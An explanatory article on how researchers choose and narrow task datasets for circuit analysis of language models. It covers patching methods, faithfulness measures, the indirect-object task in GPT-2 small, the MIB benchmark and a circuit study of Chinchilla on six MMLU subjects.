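# Choosing task subsets for circuit analysis of language models

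## What is a circuit, and why does finding one begin with a choice of inputs?

Circuit analysis tries to explain how a language model produces a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or making a verb agree with its subject. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks into algorithms that people can follow. A circuit is a small set of the model's components, together with the connections between them, that researchers think produces the behaviour.

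To look for a circuit, researchers need inputs on which the model shows the behaviour, but they rarely use every input that qualifies. They may keep a few subjects from a large exam, one sentence pattern, or only the questions the model answers well. The inputs they keep form a task subset. Most researchers expect this narrowing to make the circuit easier to find and interpret. Judging that expectation requires knowing where the inputs are used in the procedure, which is at almost every step.

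### The model as a graph

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in order to predict the next token. Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks (short for multilayer perceptron) process each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer *l* the vector at a given position is

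h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where *a* is the output of the attention heads and *f* the output of the MLP block. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues, writing in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, described components as "reading" from the stream and "writing" back to it, and the vocabulary has stuck. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

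Because the contributions add up, a component in layer 9 can still read what a component in layer 2 writes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) derives the usual graph from this fact, in which the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the first node's output can contribute to the second's input, even across many layers. A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of the nodes and some of the edges between them.

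The whole model is also a subgraph of itself, so the definition is only useful if the circuit is small. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 32,491 edges according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). For one task, an automated search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) kept 68 of them, about 0.2%.

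Using heads and blocks as nodes is a convention. Researchers can also use single neurons, which makes the search much larger. The models that Li and Subramani examined have 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

### From a named task to a set of edges

Conmy and colleagues described a workflow that several earlier studies had followed. Researchers pick a behaviour, build a dataset that elicits it, choose a metric, and decide what the nodes and edges of the graph are. They then search for the circuit by removing edges for as long as the behaviour survives. *MechRL* (2026), which trains software agents to remove the edges, restates these steps but treats everything before the search as settled once per behaviour. Conmy and colleagues describe a looser practice, in which researchers repeat the cycle with a slightly different dataset until the explanation satisfies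 them. In both accounts, the search is automated and people choose the inputs.

Subject–verb agreement is one of the tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied. The dataset consists of contrast pairs, each with a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs in a single respect. The clean prompt might be "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted one "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Comparing the two cancels out whatever they share, such as being in English, mentioning a cabinet and needing a verb next, and leaves the difference between a singular and a plural subject.

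The metric quantifies the behaviour. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recommends it over the probability of the right answer alone, because a component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. Raw probability can also miss components that suppress the right answer.

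The next step is to score every edge on every example. The direct method is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt and stores the activations, the numbers that pass along each edge. The researcher then reruns the clean prompt with one edge's value replaced by its value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference drops sharply, the edge mattered. Patching is one kind of ablation, which means switching off part of the model. Other kinds set the part to zero or to its average over many inputs.

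Patching needs a fresh run of the model for each edge, which is slow with 32,491 edges and hopeless with millions. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect from the gradient instead, that is, from how steeply the metric responds to a small change in the activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges under the name edge attribution patching, or EAP. The attribution score of an edge is the change in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient:

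score ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric.

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges. These scores can be inaccurate because a gradient gives a linear approximation, and the true response is often nonlinear. In a small model trained on code, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), although the resulting circuits still matched the known ones well. EAP-IG, a variant by Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs; they used five. On subject–verb agreement, the plain version found completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG avoided this failure. EAP-IG also performed best on average in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares circuit-finding methods across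 four tasks.

The scores so far are for single examples. To get one circuit for the task, researchers average each edge's score over the whole dataset, which hides differences between examples. An edge that scores 0.8 on half of the examples and 0 on the other half averages 0.4, the same as an edge that scores 0.4 on all of them. Researchers then rank the edges by average score and keep the highest. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports that researchers usually keep the smallest set that preserves a target share of the model's behaviour, generally at least 80%. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% with 1 to 2% of the edges.

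The last step is to test the circuit on examples not used in the scoring. Li and Subramani extracted circuits from 1,000 examples per task and tested them on 200 others. For one task, Mueller and colleagues made the test stricter by filling their private test set with names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. Such tests reveal when a circuit fits only the sentences used to find it, but not when the dataset was too narrow to begin with, because the test sentences normally come from the same source.

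### How researchers measure a circuit

The share of behaviour that a circuit preserves is its faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues and Rai and colleagues both use the formula

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here *m* is the metric, usually the logit difference. G is the full model. C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with everything ablated. Suppose that on the agreement task the full model has an average logit difference of 4 in favour of the right verb. With every edge carrying its corrupted value, the model behaves as if it had seen the other prompt and leans towards the wrong verb, at −1. The circuit alone reaches 3. Then

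f = (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 0.8.

The circuit recovers 80% of the distance between no circuit and the full model.

Faithfulness can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though people speak of it as a percentage. Models contain components that lower the score of the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the full model. If the circuit's logit difference were 5 instead of 3, f would be 6/5, or 1.2. A circuit can also do worse than no circuit at all. If it kept the parts that favour the wrong verb and lost those that correct for them, its logit difference might be −2, and f would be −0.2. A value above 1 therefore means that the circuit behaves differently from the model, not that the circuit is especially good.

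Such values occur in practice. The best-known circuit covers indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a set of course notes, reports the original result. The full model has a logit difference of 3.56 and the circuit falls short by 0.46, so it recovers 87%. (This older measure divides the circuit's score by the model's without subtracting a baseline.) *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) retested the same circuit with small changes of method. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes, while keeping the circuit's own token positions, raised the median score well above 100%, and a few scores on single prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging also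 gave substantially higher figures than averaging first. A faithfulness score is nearly impossible to interpret without a description of the ablation used.

The kind of ablation also affects which edges count as part of the circuit. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries. Replacing it with its value on another prompt, or with its average over many prompts, removes only what varies across those prompts. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer built to compute what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The model uses one of its edges only for information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation of this edge breaks the model, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but replacement changes nothing, so the edge is left out. They conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit. Narrowing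 a task also matters here, because the more alike the prompts are, the more information stays constant across them, and the less of the machinery that handles this information will appear in a circuit found by replacement.

Researchers commonly compare two circuits by their edge overlap, or Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit has four edges, another has five, and they share three, then there are six distinct edges in total and the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no edges in common score 0. Two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would overlap by about 0.026, so an overlap of 0.5 between circuits of that size is far above chance, even though half of their combined edges are not shared.

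Overlap and faithfulness measure different things. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with a circuit for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). Their node overlap was 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions and weighs every edge equally, whereas whether a circuit works may depend on a single edge.

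### The dataset is the task

Circuits depend on many decisions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists the definition of the graph, the selection of edges and the measure of faithfulness. Researchers have to state these exactly for their code to run. But as Rai and colleagues point out, a task in this literature is a human concept, such as addition, that nobody specifies formally. A dataset stands in for the task, so every later step works from the examples and the metric rather than the concept itself.

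The task depends as much on the corrupted prompts as on the clean ones. Mueller and colleagues give an example with indirect objects. If the corrupted prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different question from how the model produces the right name at all.

Researchers choose inputs narrowly because, as Conmy and colleagues observe, a clearly defined behaviour yields a circuit that is easier to interpret than the mix of circuits behind a vague one. But the choice affects every later step. In their experiments on addition, Rai and colleagues followed earlier work and kept only sums in which both numbers and the result are single tokens. If a model handled longer numbers differently, the edges involved would receive no scores, because no example would use them, and the average would not reflect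 them. Testing on new examples would not reveal the omission, since those sums are short too. The circuit could have a faithfulness near 1 and be published as the circuit for addition. A second group that began with longer numbers would be studying a different task under the same name.

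## How do researchers narrow a benchmark to inputs they can analyse?

Circuit researchers restrict their inputs in several ways, such as keeping only short sums. Most of these restrictions come from the search procedure, which needs a behaviour that the model reliably shows, a number that measures it, and a second prompt to supply replacement activations. Benchmarks written to rank models rarely meet all three needs, so researchers drop questions, drop models, or write their own questions.

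### What an input has to satisfy

Mueller and colleagues consider an analysis meaningful only if the model generally succeeds on both the original and the corrupted prompts. A model that only guesses may have no mechanism for the task. Its faithfulness scores are also unreliable, because the formula divides by the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, and when that gap is small, small fluctuations change the result a lot. If the model's logit difference is 0.1 and the empty circuit's is −0.1, the gap is only 0.2, and a circuit that scores 0.3 has a faithfulness of 2. This filter usually removes a whole pairing of model and task. For instance, GPT-2 small gets 6% of some very simple four-option questions right. Picking letters at random would give 25%, so the model presumably often writes something other than a letter.

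The answer should also be a single token, because the logit difference compares two scores at one position and an answer of three tokens takes three predictions. Whether an answer is a single token depends on how the model splits text. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used a task called Greater-Than, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with two digits that make a later year. GPT-2 small splits years into two pairs of digits and got every prompt right. Llama-3-8B, a far larger model, scored 0%. It splits a four-digit year into three digits and one, so its training data presumably almost never contained one two-digit token followed by another, and it produced blank space instead. The researchers left Llama out of this task, but its score is not evidence of whether it can compare years.

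Each prompt then needs a second prompt for patching that has a different correct answer but is otherwise nearly the same. For verb agreement, researchers can simply swap "keys" for "key". Science questions are harder to pair, because changing a word may produce nonsense or a question of a different difficulty. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues reordered the options or changed the letters that label them, which changes the correct letter but not the science. A circuit found with these pairs may therefore leave out the components that supply the scientific knowledge, since that knowledge is the same in both prompts.

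Some tasks offer too many ways to make a contrasting input for each example. WinoBias, a test of gender bias, contains sentences such as "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", where "she" refers to the doctor. A researcher could change the pronoun, the professions or both, and each choice would isolate a different part of the computation. Haklay and colleagues avoided choosing. They ablated activations by replacing them with averages over 16 examples that covered all the combinations.

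Token positions must also line up across prompts. Patching copies the activation at, say, the seventh token of one prompt into the seventh token of another. If that token is a name in one prompt and a verb in the other, the swap disturbs the grammar along with the behaviour under study. Averaging activations over many prompts has the same problem. Naturally occurring text almost never lines up this way, so researchers usually generate every prompt from one or a few templates and fill the slots with single-token words.

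Researchers also favour tasks that look algorithmic, meaning that a person can write down a short procedure for solving them in advance. Deciding which tasks qualify is a matter of judgement, and this preference excludes behaviours that seem to rest on many loose associations between words.

Many researchers then discard the examples that the model gets wrong, because they think an error shows that the mechanism failed or was absent, and including it would blur the average. Haklay and colleagues did this for sentences with indirect objects. Judging by the accuracies they report for one of their two word orders, the filter removes about 8% of the prompts for GPT-2 small and 28% for Llama-3-8B. For WinoBias, they instead kept only prompts on which bias led the model to the wrong answer, because they wanted to explain the bias. Keeping only correct answers is therefore sensible for explaining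 how a model succeeds, but it removes the cases needed to study its failures.

The filter removes more examples when the model must answer both prompts in a pair correctly. On the second track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, researchers try to locate one intermediate quantity inside the model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. They drop an example if the model errs on the original prompt or on any prompt paired with it. Gemma-2 2B, one of the models on that track, has 65% accuracy on addition. If its errors were independent, it would get both prompts right in only 42% of pairs (0.65 × 0.65), and the filter would remove more than half of them.

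### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) designed the dataset that most later work has copied or reacted to. Earlier studies had mostly explained simple behaviours in small models or described larger models in general terms. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain one behaviour of a real language model in detail, and they chose GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

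Their sentences all follow the pattern of the one about Mary and John. An opening clause names two people, and the main clause repeats one of the names as its subject. The model has to supply the other name as the indirect object.

The researchers generated the sentences from 15 templates. One has the form "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A", and another concerns friends who find something. In two of the templates, the pair have a long argument and then one says something to the other instead of giving an object. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from hand-made lists of 20 common words. Each name, place and object is one token long, so that positions match when the researchers average activations. Some of the sentences are silly because the templates are filled at random.

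Each template comes in two orders. In the ABBA order the indirect object appears first ("Mary and John … John … Mary"), and in the BABA order the subject does ("John and Mary … John … Mary"). Without both versions, a model could succeed by always copying the first name or always the second. The two orders also let the researchers test what information four attention heads pass on. They took the heads' activations from prompts with the two names swapped and inserted them into the original prompts. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. When they instead used activations from prompts that repeated the other name but kept the repeated name in the same position, the difference fell only to 1.77. These heads evidently pass on more information about where the repeated name first appeared than about which name it was. The experiment would be very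 hard to run on sentences with no common structure.

The researchers made the contrast prompts by filling the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These prompts are grammatical, but no name is repeated and no single answer stands out. To ablate a head at a given position, the researchers replaced its output with its average output at that position over the contrast prompts. They averaged within each template separately, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

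The companion post *some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes a mistake that led to this design. The researchers first averaged over the original sentences. This removed the identity of the repeated name but kept the information that some name was repeated, since that was true of every sentence. As a result, ablating the heads that detect repetition had little effect, and these heads looked unimportant. When the researchers kept the same model and sentences under study but averaged over contrast prompts with three different names, they found that the heads mattered.

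The metric was the logit difference between the two names. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and the right name was the more probable of the two 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of the right name was 49%. Nearly all of the remainder must have gone to words other than the two names, since the wrong name accounts for only a percent or two. The metric therefore narrows the task further, from predicting the next word to choosing between two names when the next word will be a name. This excludes components that make the model expect a name in the first place.

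Other ways of scoring give lower figures. GPT-2 small reached 92% when Mueller and colleagues let it generate an answer freely, and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Averages over random names also hide clusters of failure. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran the model on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that fit the BABA templates and word lists. It preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them, about 125,000 sentences. But when Lisa was the subject and Katie the indirect object, the average logit difference was 0.02, so the model had hardly any preference. A filter for correct answers would remove many of these Lisa and Katie sentences while barely changing the overall count.

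Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and an interpretable algorithm solves it. The algorithm finds all the names so far, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, and its main groups correspond to these steps. One group detects that a name has occurred before, a second steers attention away from that name, and a third copies the remaining name to the output.

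The researchers explain their choice more frankly in the companion post. They picked the task largely because it is a "crisp, algorithmic task" and so easier to interpret. They argued that a model is more likely to carry out a procedure with discrete steps using discrete components, and to use one circuit rather than an ensemble of them. Such tasks also make it easy to generate prompts with a known right answer. They called this approach "streetlight interpretability" because it selects for behaviours that are easy to interpret, and warned that their task was probably unrepresentative for that reason.

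They were also unsure that they had found a single circuit. They could not explain why the standard deviation of the logit difference was about 40%, and they thought each template probably used a slightly different circuit. If so, their result is the circuit most active across the 15 templates. In a reply to a reader, they suggested that meaning could matter too, since a bone might be given to a dog, whereas a kiss more plausibly goes to a person. They had not looked for such differences, because they always averaged over the full set of sentences.

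The templates also made the algorithm look more general than it is. None of them repeats the indirect object, so discarding the repeated name always gives the right answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

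Later researchers have also chosen these sentences because others had already used them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* lists the existing literature among its reasons, along with the one-token answer and the controlled templates. It also needed a task on which the model sometimes fails, because it studies failure. Researchers have therefore used the same sentences both in studies that discard wrong answers and in studies that analyse them.

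### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark chose its tasks

Mueller and colleagues chose tasks for the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods, so the tasks had to vary in the reasoning they require, their difficulty and the form of the answer. They chose two of the four tasks, indirect object identification and arithmetic, because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not. They warned that if everyone keeps working on the same tasks, methods may improve only on those narrow sets of inputs.

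The filters shaped all four tasks. For the indirect-object task, Mueller and colleagues generated 40,000 sentences and made sure that every name was a single token in every model. The arithmetic task consists of addition and subtraction with numbers of at most two digits. They listed every possible pair of numbers and put each into six wordings, which gave about 75,000 questions.

The third task is simple multiple choice. Each of its 260 questions states the colour of an object and then asks for it (a box is brown, what colour is a box?). The model only has to match the colour to the right letter. This design separates the skill of answering multiple-choice questions from subject knowledge, whereas a normal exam tests both together.

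The fourth task, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), is the only one that developers commonly use to compare state-of-the-art models. Its grade-school science questions are split into an Easy set of about 5,000 and a Challenge set of about 2,500. Mueller and colleagues kept the original four-option format and analysed the two sets separately because the models do much better on the Easy set.

The benchmark covers four ordinary language models and a fifth that the researchers trained to solve the indirect-object task with a circuit they knew in advance, so that they could check directly which edges a method recovers. The table gives the accuracy of the four ordinary models and marks the combinations for which Mueller and colleagues then evaluated circuits.

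| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 92%, kept | 99%, kept | 83%, kept | 71%, kept |
| Addition | 0% | 37% | 65% | 96%, kept |
| Subtraction | 10% | 29% | 43% | 88%, kept |
| Simple multiple choice | 6% | 100%, kept | 100%, kept | 92%, kept |
| ARC Easy | 3% | 73% | 79%, kept | 93%, kept |
| ARC Challenge | 3% | 58% | 59% | 79%, kept |

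Half of the 24 combinations remain. GPT-2 small is kept only for indirect objects, and only Llama-3.1 8B is kept for the hardest questions. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), who organised a follow-up competition, state the rule as a minimum accuracy of 75% in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The one exception in the table is Llama-3.1, which is kept for indirect objects with 71% even though Qwen-2.5 is excluded from ARC Easy with 73%. Mueller and colleagues say they left Gemma and Qwen out of arithmetic because these models treat each digit as a separate token, but both would have missed the accuracy threshold anyway.

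For ARC, researchers narrowed the choice of models rather than the questions. Researchers can also select questions to suit a model, as in a study of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla that kept six subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

MIB applies the same methods to all its tasks, so its scores give a rough indication of how much the task matters. Mueller and colleagues computed faithfulness for circuits of many sizes and measured the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower values are better. Randomly chosen edges score about 0.74. For Llama-3.1, the only model they evaluated on every task, the best method scored 0.01 on indirect objects, 0.00 on arithmetic, 0.09 on the colour questions, 0.11 on ARC Easy and 0.18 on ARC Challenge.

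The circuits track the model most closely on the two tasks researchers have studied longest and least closely on the hardest exam questions. Narrowness may not explain this difference, because the colour questions are as repetitive as any dataset in the benchmark, yet their score is close to that of ARC Easy. The colour questions also provide only 110 examples for finding the circuit, compared with 10,000 for indirect objects, and the methods may suit the tasks on which researchers developed them.

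Arad and colleagues reused the benchmark's tasks, models and measures in an open competition for new methods. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. All three reported results for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Only one reported a result for ARC Easy, for a single model, and none reported any for ARC Challenge. The teams did most of their work on the most familiar task, although the benchmark also included a realistic one. The organisers note that missing results may come from limits on memory, running time or access to hardware.

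One team filtered edges instead of inputs, because an edge's attribution score could be positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. They recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and removed edges whose scores had an unstable sign. Combined with two changes to how edges are selected, this method scored 0.03 on ARC Easy with Gemma-2, compared with 0.04 for the best existing method (lower is better). On the colour questions with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of ordinary edge attribution patching.

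### Tasks made to measure

Larger models pass the accuracy filter on more tasks, but researchers still tend to choose tasks with short, checkable answers. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) studied CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for programming. They adapted a task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that earlier language models did poorly on. The model has to evaluate Boolean expressions, which combine "True" and "False" with "and", "or" and "not". The task meets nearly every requirement above because a known procedure solves it, it has only two possible answers, and changing one word can reverse the result.

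In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI simplified the model as well as the task. They trained transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so that each component connects to few others, and wrote narrow tasks about Python code by hand. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The rule is simple, and the model only has to choose between two tokens. Because of both simplifications, a small circuit for closing strings is weak evidence about how an ordinary model handles a broader task.

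### Relaxing the need for equal-length prompts

The requirement for aligned positions excludes more ordinary text than any other filter, and researchers have gone further towards relaxing it than the others. Automated methods can avoid it by summing each edge's scores over all the positions in a prompt, but this loses information. If an edge scores +5 at one name and −5 at another, the sum is 0 and the edge looks useless. An edge with a small effect at every position can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

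Haklay and colleagues tested how much edge rankings for the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small change when positive and negative scores can cancel across positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between a ranking that allowed cancellation and one that prevented it. When they kept the method the same and changed only the sample of sentences, the difference was 3.9%.

To account for position, one study scored each edge separately at each position, including the connections through which attention heads carry information between positions. This is straightforward for Greater-Than, where every prompt comes from one template and has the same number of tokens. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit that ignores position must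 include an edge at every position or none, while a position-aware circuit can include it only where it matters.

For prompts of different lengths they introduced schemas. A schema divides every prompt into the same series of labelled spans, each of which can contain any number of tokens. In Greater-Than-style sentences about events, "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span "Subject". The method then works as follows:

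1. It scores every edge between the actual token positions of each prompt.
2. It adds up the scores of all the edges that run between the same components in the same two spans.
3. It averages these sums over the dataset and builds a circuit whose positions are spans.
4. To test the circuit, it converts each span back into the tokens of the particular prompt.

In symbols, the score of an edge *e* between spans is

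g(e) = (1/|D|) · Σₓ Σ g(e′, x),

where *D* is the dataset, the outer sum runs over its prompts *x*, and the inner sum runs over the token-level edges e′ that belong to *e* in that prompt. Suppose that an edge scores 0.4 at "war" in one prompt, and 0.3 and 0.2 at the two words of "Black Plague" in another. The sums are 0.4 and 0.5, and the score for the span is 0.45. Positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span, so the way the spans divide the prompt affects the result.

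Writing a schema by hand takes knowledge of both the dataset and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose schemas and apply them. For Greater-Than, it at first put all four digits of the starting year into one span, whereas the human schema separated the first two from the last two. Small circuits based on its schema were less faithful than those based on the human one. When the researchers also told it which tokens most influenced the model under study, it split the digits the same way the human schema did, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human schemas.

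They tested the method on Greater-Than and indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and on indirect object identification and WinoBias in Llama-3-8B. They measured faithfulness by whether the circuit predicted the same token as the full model. In all four cases, circuits that distinguished between token positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't.

Schemas also restrict which prompts researchers can analyse together. The researchers discard prompts to which the language model cannot correctly apply the schema, and accept a run if at least 90% of the prompts remain. More importantly, the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. The ABBA and BABA sentences break this rule because the subject and the indirect object swap places. Wang and colleagues had analysed the two orders together by tracking a few key tokens, such as the two names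 and the last word, wherever they appeared. Haklay and colleagues had to split the sentences into two datasets, and used only ABBA for their main results. A single schema could cover both orders only by putting the two names in the same span, which would mix the signals from the name to copy and the name to avoid. They also divided WinoBias, which they had built from 33 pairs of templates, into eight datasets according to the pronoun, the stereotype and the position of the correct answer.

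## What did restricting MMLU to six subjects show about Chinchilla?

In 2023, circuit researchers still worked mostly with small models such as GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from six of the 57 subjects in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of roughly 16,000 questions. Their study is the clearest example of choosing a task subset by subject.

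### Six subjects and one step of the task

Lieberum and colleagues restricted MMLU to six subjects on which Chinchilla does particularly well, "with the assumption that this makes it easier to identify the circuit". They do not name the subjects or defend the assumption further. The restriction likely helps because Chinchilla makes fewer errors on these subjects, so fewer wrong answers add noise to the average scores.

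To answer an MMLU question, a model has to work out which option is right and then output that option's letter. The researchers also narrowed their study to the second step, because it looked algorithmic, and left knowledge retrieval to future work.

This step alone was too hard for smaller models. The researchers tested three sizes of Chinchilla on all of MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt. They scored each model's choice of letter and, separately, its choice of option text.

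| Model size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

Guessing gives 25%, and the 7B model is close to that by letter but reaches 32% by text. This suggests that it has some relevant knowledge but cannot turn it into a letter. A six-point gap is weak evidence, so the researchers also wrote synthetic questions that require no knowledge. In one, the task is to pick the option that corresponds to "concent" from four word fragments, one of which is "concent". Only the 70B model did better than chance. The smaller models did restrict their guesses to the four letters. Their average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the right letter, was about 1.39, the same as for a model that gives each letter 25%.

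The researchers gave this as a reason to study a large model, since the 7B model lacked the ability. They added that size probably mattered only because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data. Later models fit that explanation. Qwen-2.5 0.5B, 140 times smaller than Chinchilla, answered every colour question in the MIB benchmark correctly.

### Finding 45 components

Each prompt opens with a sentence about a knowledgeable AI that answers questions on the subject. The question and four options follow, labelled (A) to (D), and the prompt ends with "Answer: (". It includes the open bracket because Chinchilla otherwise spreads its prediction over several nearly identical tokens for the same letter. The researchers left out the worked examples for the circuit analysis.

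Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, which makes 5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks. The researchers first ranked these components by their direct effect, meaning what a component's output adds to the final logits without passing through any other component. Since all outputs add up in the residual stream, one run of the model per prompt gives the direct effect of every component:

Δ(p) = W · f(p) / RMS(p).

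Here *f*(*p*) is the component's output on prompt *p*, and *W* is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. RMS(*p*) is the root mean square of that vector, by which the model divides before the conversion. To isolate the choice between letters, the researchers subtracted the average over the four of them:

net effect = Δ(correct letter) − mean of Δ(A), Δ(B), Δ(C) and Δ(D).

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of A and 1 to the logits of B, C and D. The mean is 1.5, so the head's net effect is 1.5 when A is correct and −0.5 when B is. A head that adds 3 to all four letters has a net effect of 0, even if the model would not output a letter without it. The researchers found several components of this kind while exploring and left them out.

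They averaged the net effects over 128 prompts drawn at random from the six subjects. A few components had moderately large effects, and many had small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks), less than 1% of the model's total, accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect. The 80% is not a faithfulness score, because the sum leaves out components that consistently lower the right answer's logit, as well as those that act only through other components and so have no direct effect.

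The researchers then measured total effects by activation patching. They drew two prompts at random, copied one component's activation from the first prompt into a run on the second, and recorded the change in the logit of the first prompt's correct letter. The two prompts could differ in length and wording, since the researchers were patching at the final token. The results were untidy:

- Total effects tracked direct effects only somewhat, and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation.
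- When B was the correct answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative total effect. The researchers did not know why.
- Effects varied so much between prompts that a component with a median of zero could still matter a lot on some of them.

Because of these problems, they did not use total effects to shorten the list.

Patching all 45 components together worked better, recovering most of the model's loss and accuracy on the six subjects, so these components do carry the information about which letter is right. This test is still easier to pass than the usual test of faithfulness, because the copied activations come from a complete run with every earlier component intact. Lieberum and colleagues therefore describe this kind of analysis as finding a cross-section of the circuit rather than all the nodes that matter.

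### What the heads do

The researchers looked at where the 32 heads attended from the final token, that is, which tokens they drew most information from, and sorted them into four rough groups:

- **Correct letter heads** attend to the letter of the right option and raise its logit. The component with the largest direct effect in the whole model, head 62 of layer 40, belongs to this group.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four letters.
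- **Single letter heads** attend mostly to one particular letter, regardless of which option is right.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens. The researchers think these heads strengthen a signal that is already there.

The groups are not sharply separated. Most of the 13 MLP blocks are also specialised. They help strongly when one or two particular letters are correct, but have little effect or even do harm when the answer is another letter. The researchers concluded that a model can perform well in general by combining components that follow a general rule with others that do not. Restricting the subjects and studying a single step therefore did not reduce the circuit to one simple procedure.

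The heads attend to the letters themselves rather than to the text of the right option. In a transformer, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the letter B comes before the text of option B, so the activations at that letter cannot depend on the text. The model has therefore most likely identified the right option before these heads look up its letter. The researchers could not rule out that some heads both identify the option and look up its letter, because the activations at a letter can include information about the options above it.

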